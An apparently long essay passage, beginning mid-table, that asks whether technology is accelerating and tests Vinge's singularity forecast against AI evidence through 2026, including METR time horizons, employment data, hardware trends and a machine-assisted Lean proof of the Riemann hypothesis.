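| Electricity (homes) | 8 percent in 1907 | 68 percent in 1930 | 23 |
| Radio (homes) | 10 percent in 1925 | 67 percent in 1935 | 10 |
| Television (homes) | 9 percent in 1950 | 65 percent in 1955 | 5 |
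| Internet (adults) | 14 percent in 1995 | 68 percent in 2005 | 10 |

Adoption sped up until the 1950s, but no later technology has clearly spread faster than television. Smartphones came close, rising from 35 percent of adults in 2011 to 77 percent in 2016. Generative AI may be spreading faster. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of working-age Americans were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. But trying a free website on a phone you already own is a much smaller step than buying a television in 1950 or wiring a house in 1907. Such comparisons also leave out inventions that spread slowly or not at all, because people rarely talk about them.

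Stronger evidence comes from a 2010 study by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies. A country with one tractor counts as having adopted the tractor, even though that does little for most of its farmers. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries now get new technologies sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has widened.

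The historian David Edgerton thinks it is misleading to date technology by its invention. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he looked at which things people used. The German army took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941, though people remember the war for its tanks and aircraft. Around 2000, the world's factories made more than twice as many bicycles as cars. Coal, which Adams used as his measure, is another example. He expected new forces to overtake it, and they did arrive, but people now burn more than ten times as much coal as in 1900.

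Edgerton's point means that a list of inventions exaggerates how much of life has changed. Someone who gets up in a brick house, puts on cotton clothes, eats bread and cycles to work has used several old technologies before looking at a screen. Invention could still be accelerating, since new things could arrive faster while old ones remain.

### Three kinds of acceleration, and the feeling of it

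The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argued in *Social Acceleration* that people use the word "acceleration" for three different things. Technical acceleration means transport, communication and production get faster. The acceleration of social change means jobs, families and customs last less time, so past experience goes out of date sooner. The acceleration of the pace of life means people do more in a day, or feel they have to.

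Rosa argued that faster technology often fails to give people more free time because the number of tasks can grow faster than the speed of each one. Suppose a letter takes 12 minutes to write and an email takes 3. Someone who goes from writing 5 letters a day to 40 emails a day now spends two hours on correspondence instead of one.

Technology has accelerated very unevenly, most clearly in fields that handle information. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, and Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) contrasted progress in sequencing and internet bandwidth with Huebner's gloomier count. Airliners, however, haven't become faster in sixty years. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of a book by Vaclav Smil, describes the argument that the growth of digital technology has misled people about every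 other field. There is no obvious way to combine progress in genome sequencing and air travel into one speed. Critical-Theory's *Hartmut Rosa’s ‘Social Acceleration,’ Reviewed* raises the same problem with comparing progress in railways and computers.

Social change is harder to measure, and some figures count against Rosa's view that it is speeding up. About one American in five moved home each year in the 1950s, but fewer than one in ten does now. The typical American worker had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024. These figures suggest that ordinary life isn't becoming less stable in every respect, though they don't cover beliefs, manners or the content of people's jobs, which may well have changed faster.

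Time diaries, in which people record what they do through the day, offer a direct test of whether feelings are a good guide to the pace of life. They show that Americans had roughly four to nine more hours of leisure a week in 2003 than in 1965. Over much of that period, the share who told researchers they always felt rushed rose, from about a quarter in 1965 to 38 percent in 1992. Leisure may have become more fragmented, and averages don't show how parents with two jobs fared, but people still felt more hurried while their free time was growing.

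The feeling of acceleration is weak evidence because people would probably have it even if technology changed at a fast but steady rate. Someone who learned to use new devices easily at twenty would find it tiring at sixty, and would sincerely report that the world had sped up. Her children would report the same thing forty years later. Adams was in his sixties when he wrote that the average mind could no longer keep up.

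## Vinge's forecast and signs compared with AI up to 2026

Vinge set two deadlines in his 1993 paper. In the summary he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast that always lies thirty years ahead can never be proved wrong. The first deadline passed without any known superhuman mind, and as of 2026 the second is four years away.

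Vinge stood by the second deadline. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), his essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, described five routes to the event. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought any of them could succeed by 2030. In a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) said that a singularity between 2005 and 2030 was still the most likely outcome, short of a catastrophe. He died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of that period.

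The forecast depended on computers matching the brain's raw power. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants expected this to take ten to forty years, or until between 2002 and 2032. Moravec later estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single AI chip of a type sold since 2022 can perform about 10¹⁵, though at low numerical precision.

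In 1992 a minority suspected that each neuron does far more computation than most people assumed, which would have left computers as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge thought there might never be a singularity if they were right. The fastest machines of the time performed somewhat under 10¹¹ operations a second, so even this view requires less than 10²¹, which a million of today's chips could supply together. Lack of computing power is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt the forecast.

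### The signs Vinge listed

In an April 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) advised programmers not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated. He preferred to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. The table lists the main symptoms he gave in 1993, 2005 and 2007.

| Sign | Points to | Year given | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher level jobs | Singularity | 1993 | Mixed |
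| True technological unemployment | Singularity | 1993 | Absent |
| Ideas spread faster | Singularity | 1993 | Mixed |
| The idea of a singularity becomes commonplace | Singularity | 1993 | Present |
| The event surprises even researchers | Singularity | 1993 | Mixed |
| Programming becomes a kind of training or teaching | Singularity | 2005 | Present |
| Hardware curves level off | Failure | 1993 | Absent |
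| Demand for computing falls behind | Failure | 2005, 2007 | Absent |
| Large software projects fail | Failure | 2005, 2007 | Mixed |
| More software brings less payoff | Failure | 2005 | Mixed |

### What METR's time horizons count

The best-known evidence on what machines can take over comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

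*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a machine can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could do them at once. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. The tasks also come with clear instructions and most can be scored by a computer, which is unusual in ordinary jobs. METR found that models do worse on messier work.

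METR's latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, while the best model in March 2025 managed about an hour. The table compares this pace with the estimates METR (2026) published in January.

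| Models included | Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Latest estimate | November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The shorter doubling times mean a higher growth rate, so by this measure AI progress has accelerated since the early 2020s. It is much less clear that progress is still accelerating, because the latest estimate is a little longer than METR's January estimate of 89 days. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show a slowdown either. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola.

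The trend has held up fairly well under outside checks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024. Horizons have since grown at least as fast on the harder tasks, which suggests that the acceleration is real.

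The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. In March, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. METR had only about 230 tasks at the time, and none took a person more than 30 hours.

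### Acceleration inside one company

METR has also studied whether research at Anthropic is accelerating. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

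Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to double in speed for reasons plausibly due to AI. She also thinks a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But one doubling can't show that it will compound, because that depends on the returns to AI research, which are still uncertain.

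### Whether machines are taking over higher-level jobs

Vinge's 1993 examples of automation were programs for algebra and computer-aided design, which took over drudgery. AI systems now do parts of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

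The intern's performance is uneven across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). The 46 percent success rate suggests a time horizon of a few hours on the company's own work, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests.

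The gap widens if employees want reliable results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared companies' internal records with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the companies' own models are compared with their benchmark scores, the gap narrows to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

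Some of that gap probably comes from badly described tasks. If 15 percent of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible as described, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. But experienced employees are expected to handle badly described tasks, so failures on them still count partly as a shortcoming of the models.

In his April 2005 talk, Vinge predicted that software near the singularity would include "Mongo Projects", very large things that people badly want but can describe only incompletely, though they are sure they will recognise success. Current models are weakest at work with such loosely defined goals. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than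 people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the tests designed by newer models as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

This sign is mixed because machines have taken over many tasks that once needed a highly trained person, but few whole jobs.

### Technological unemployment

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "true" technological unemployment was already arriving and that truly productive work was passing to an ever smaller elite. But the number of people on American payrolls grew from about 111 million in 1993 to about 159 million in 2025.

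The latest figures don't show mass unemployment from AI either. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American business output outside farming grew slightly faster than output per hour, so hours worked rose by about 0.2 percent. That growth is weak, but hours would have fallen if machines had been replacing workers faster than employers found other work for them.

Employment can fall in particular groups even when the total does not. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Employers may be using AI for the simple work they used to give beginners, but firms that overhired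 during the pandemic might also have cut back on beginners first. The study predates the much stronger agents of 2026. Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would be an early symptom in a few occupations, not the general condition Vinge described.

### The spread of ideas and the surprise of researchers

Vinge thought that new ideas took decades to enter the general culture when he began writing, but only about eighteen months by 1993. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Nobody has a good measure of how fast ideas spread, but mathematicians can now accept a major result much faster. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a referee's question exposed a gap, and the corrected proof appeared in print in May 1995. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after its release. Computers did the checking,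 though, and people may need years to absorb the proof's ideas.

Vinge predicted that the notion of a singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, and heads of AI companies now debate in public whether it has begun. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion spread slowly after his 1965 paper, but 61 years later, Cotra reports, Anthropic told investors in the documents for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The spread of these ideas is weak evidence that the event is near, because an idea can become popular without being true.

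AI progress has been both faster and slower than researchers expected. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although it comes from harder tasks. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

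By November 2026 some experts were sharply revising their views. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some of them thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. But Vinge described surprise at the event itself. He imagined researchers protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic", and in 2008 he pictured a long series of experiments until one finally worked and transformed the world within hours. Wrong benchmark forecasts are a much milder surprise, and today's models improve through many releases that companies announce in advance.

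### Hardware and the demand for it

In 1993 Vinge wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer automate the design work. The clock speeds of ordinary processors mostly stopped rising around 2004, but the cause was heat, and makers kept raising total performance by putting more processors on each chip. Graphics chips, which run many simple calculations at once, turned out to work well for training neural networks.

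In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is still fast growth, at 2.5 times a year, but it is down from about six times in 2023. Epoch's figure combines better chips with larger numbers of them, so it depends on money and electricity as well as engineering, whereas Vinge's hardware trend was mainly about better machines.

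His other hardware sign was weak demand. In 2007 Vinge described how an "Age of Failed Dreams" might begin, with programmers failing to make use of faster machines, customers no longer wanting them, and manufacturers slowing down even though no physical barrier is in sight. So far demand has been strong. Buyers took all those extra AI chips, and according to Udinmwen some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents' work a day. But heavy buying reflects what companies expect to earn, and they could cut back quickly if the earnings don't come.

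Software has contributed more to AI progress than Vinge's forecast assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. This supports Chalmers's view that hardware alone was a poor guide to the date. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

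In September 2005 Vinge suggested a law that would make the singularity fail: the effectiveness of software rises at best with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential growth in hardware would then bring only linear growth in what software can do. Whether software has kept up with hardware depends partly on the units. Time horizons have grown exponentially, which seems to refute the law, and employers pay more for longer tasks. But Fithian found that above 30 minutes, a task's difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so progress measured by difficulty has been much closer to linear.

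### Software projects and the gap between code and releases

Large software projects still fail. In 2005 the FBI abandoned a case-management system after spending about $170 million, and in 2011 the British government began dismantling a national medical records programme that cost roughly £10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Vinge expected such failures to discourage customers from buying better hardware, but they didn't. He also expected software creation to remain "the province of software engineering" if the singularity failed to arrive. Developers now train their most capable systems on data instead of writing out the rules, as he predicted in 2005 would happen on the approach to a singularity. Those systems write much of the remaining code.

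The benefits are harder to find. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, coding activity per release more than doubled. This looks like one of Vinge's signs of failure from 2005, "more and more software bloat with less and less payoff".

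Other explanations are more hopeful. Developers may be fixing old faults or trying ideas they would once have left alone, and neither has to produce a new release. People also still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade someone to use it, and AI can speed up the coding without speeding up any of these.

The time spent checking an agent's work can by itself cancel the time the agent saves. Suppose a task would take an engineer eight hours, and an agent does it correctly half the time at almost no cost. If she needs one hour to check the result, she spends five hours on average, because half the time she must also do the task herself. If she needs four hours to check it, she spends eight on average and saves no time. A longer time horizon helps her only if checking doesn't take correspondingly longer. Mathematics in Lean is an unusually favourable case because the computer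 does the checking.

This is one reason why faster progress in AI has not yet led to faster change in society. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year, coding activity rose at most to 2.8 times its former level, releases rose to 1.3 times, and output per hour across the US economy is growing at about its long-run average. The gains get smaller at each step from AI capability to coding, releases and the wider economy, but the figures cover different groups and periods, so they can't be read as one chain of cause and effect.

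Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this pattern to last. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their view fits the evidence on releases and employment better than a forecast based only on time horizons.

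It applies less well to AI research itself, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers or regulators. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of such research seriously. If it succeeded, a superhuman mind could exist before most offices had changed how they work. So far, though, AI has produced a lot of code but few new products. This looks less like Vinge's singularity than like the glut of unabsorbed riches he expected if superhuman minds did not emerge.

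### Whether anyone has built a superhuman mind

Mathematics is the strongest evidence that machines are approaching superhuman intelligence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and a version posted five days later had only 76,000. The proof also settles the generalised hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians had tried to prove the original conjecture for 167 years, but none succeeded until a machine helped.

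Alpöge guided the approach at first but has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Their collaboration resembles the human-computer teams that Vinge recommended. If such a team counts as a single mind, it is arguably superhuman at proving theorems, but it would still have to surpass people at everything else.

No publicly known system meets Vinge's definition, which requires a mind to surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. Models don't design useful tests or judge philosophical arguments as well as people do, and either shortcoming is enough to rule them out. They are faster than people at the tasks they complete but lack human judgment on many others, so they don't quite amount to weak superhumanity either. METR's horizons cover only public models, and AI companies may have stronger ones that they have not released.
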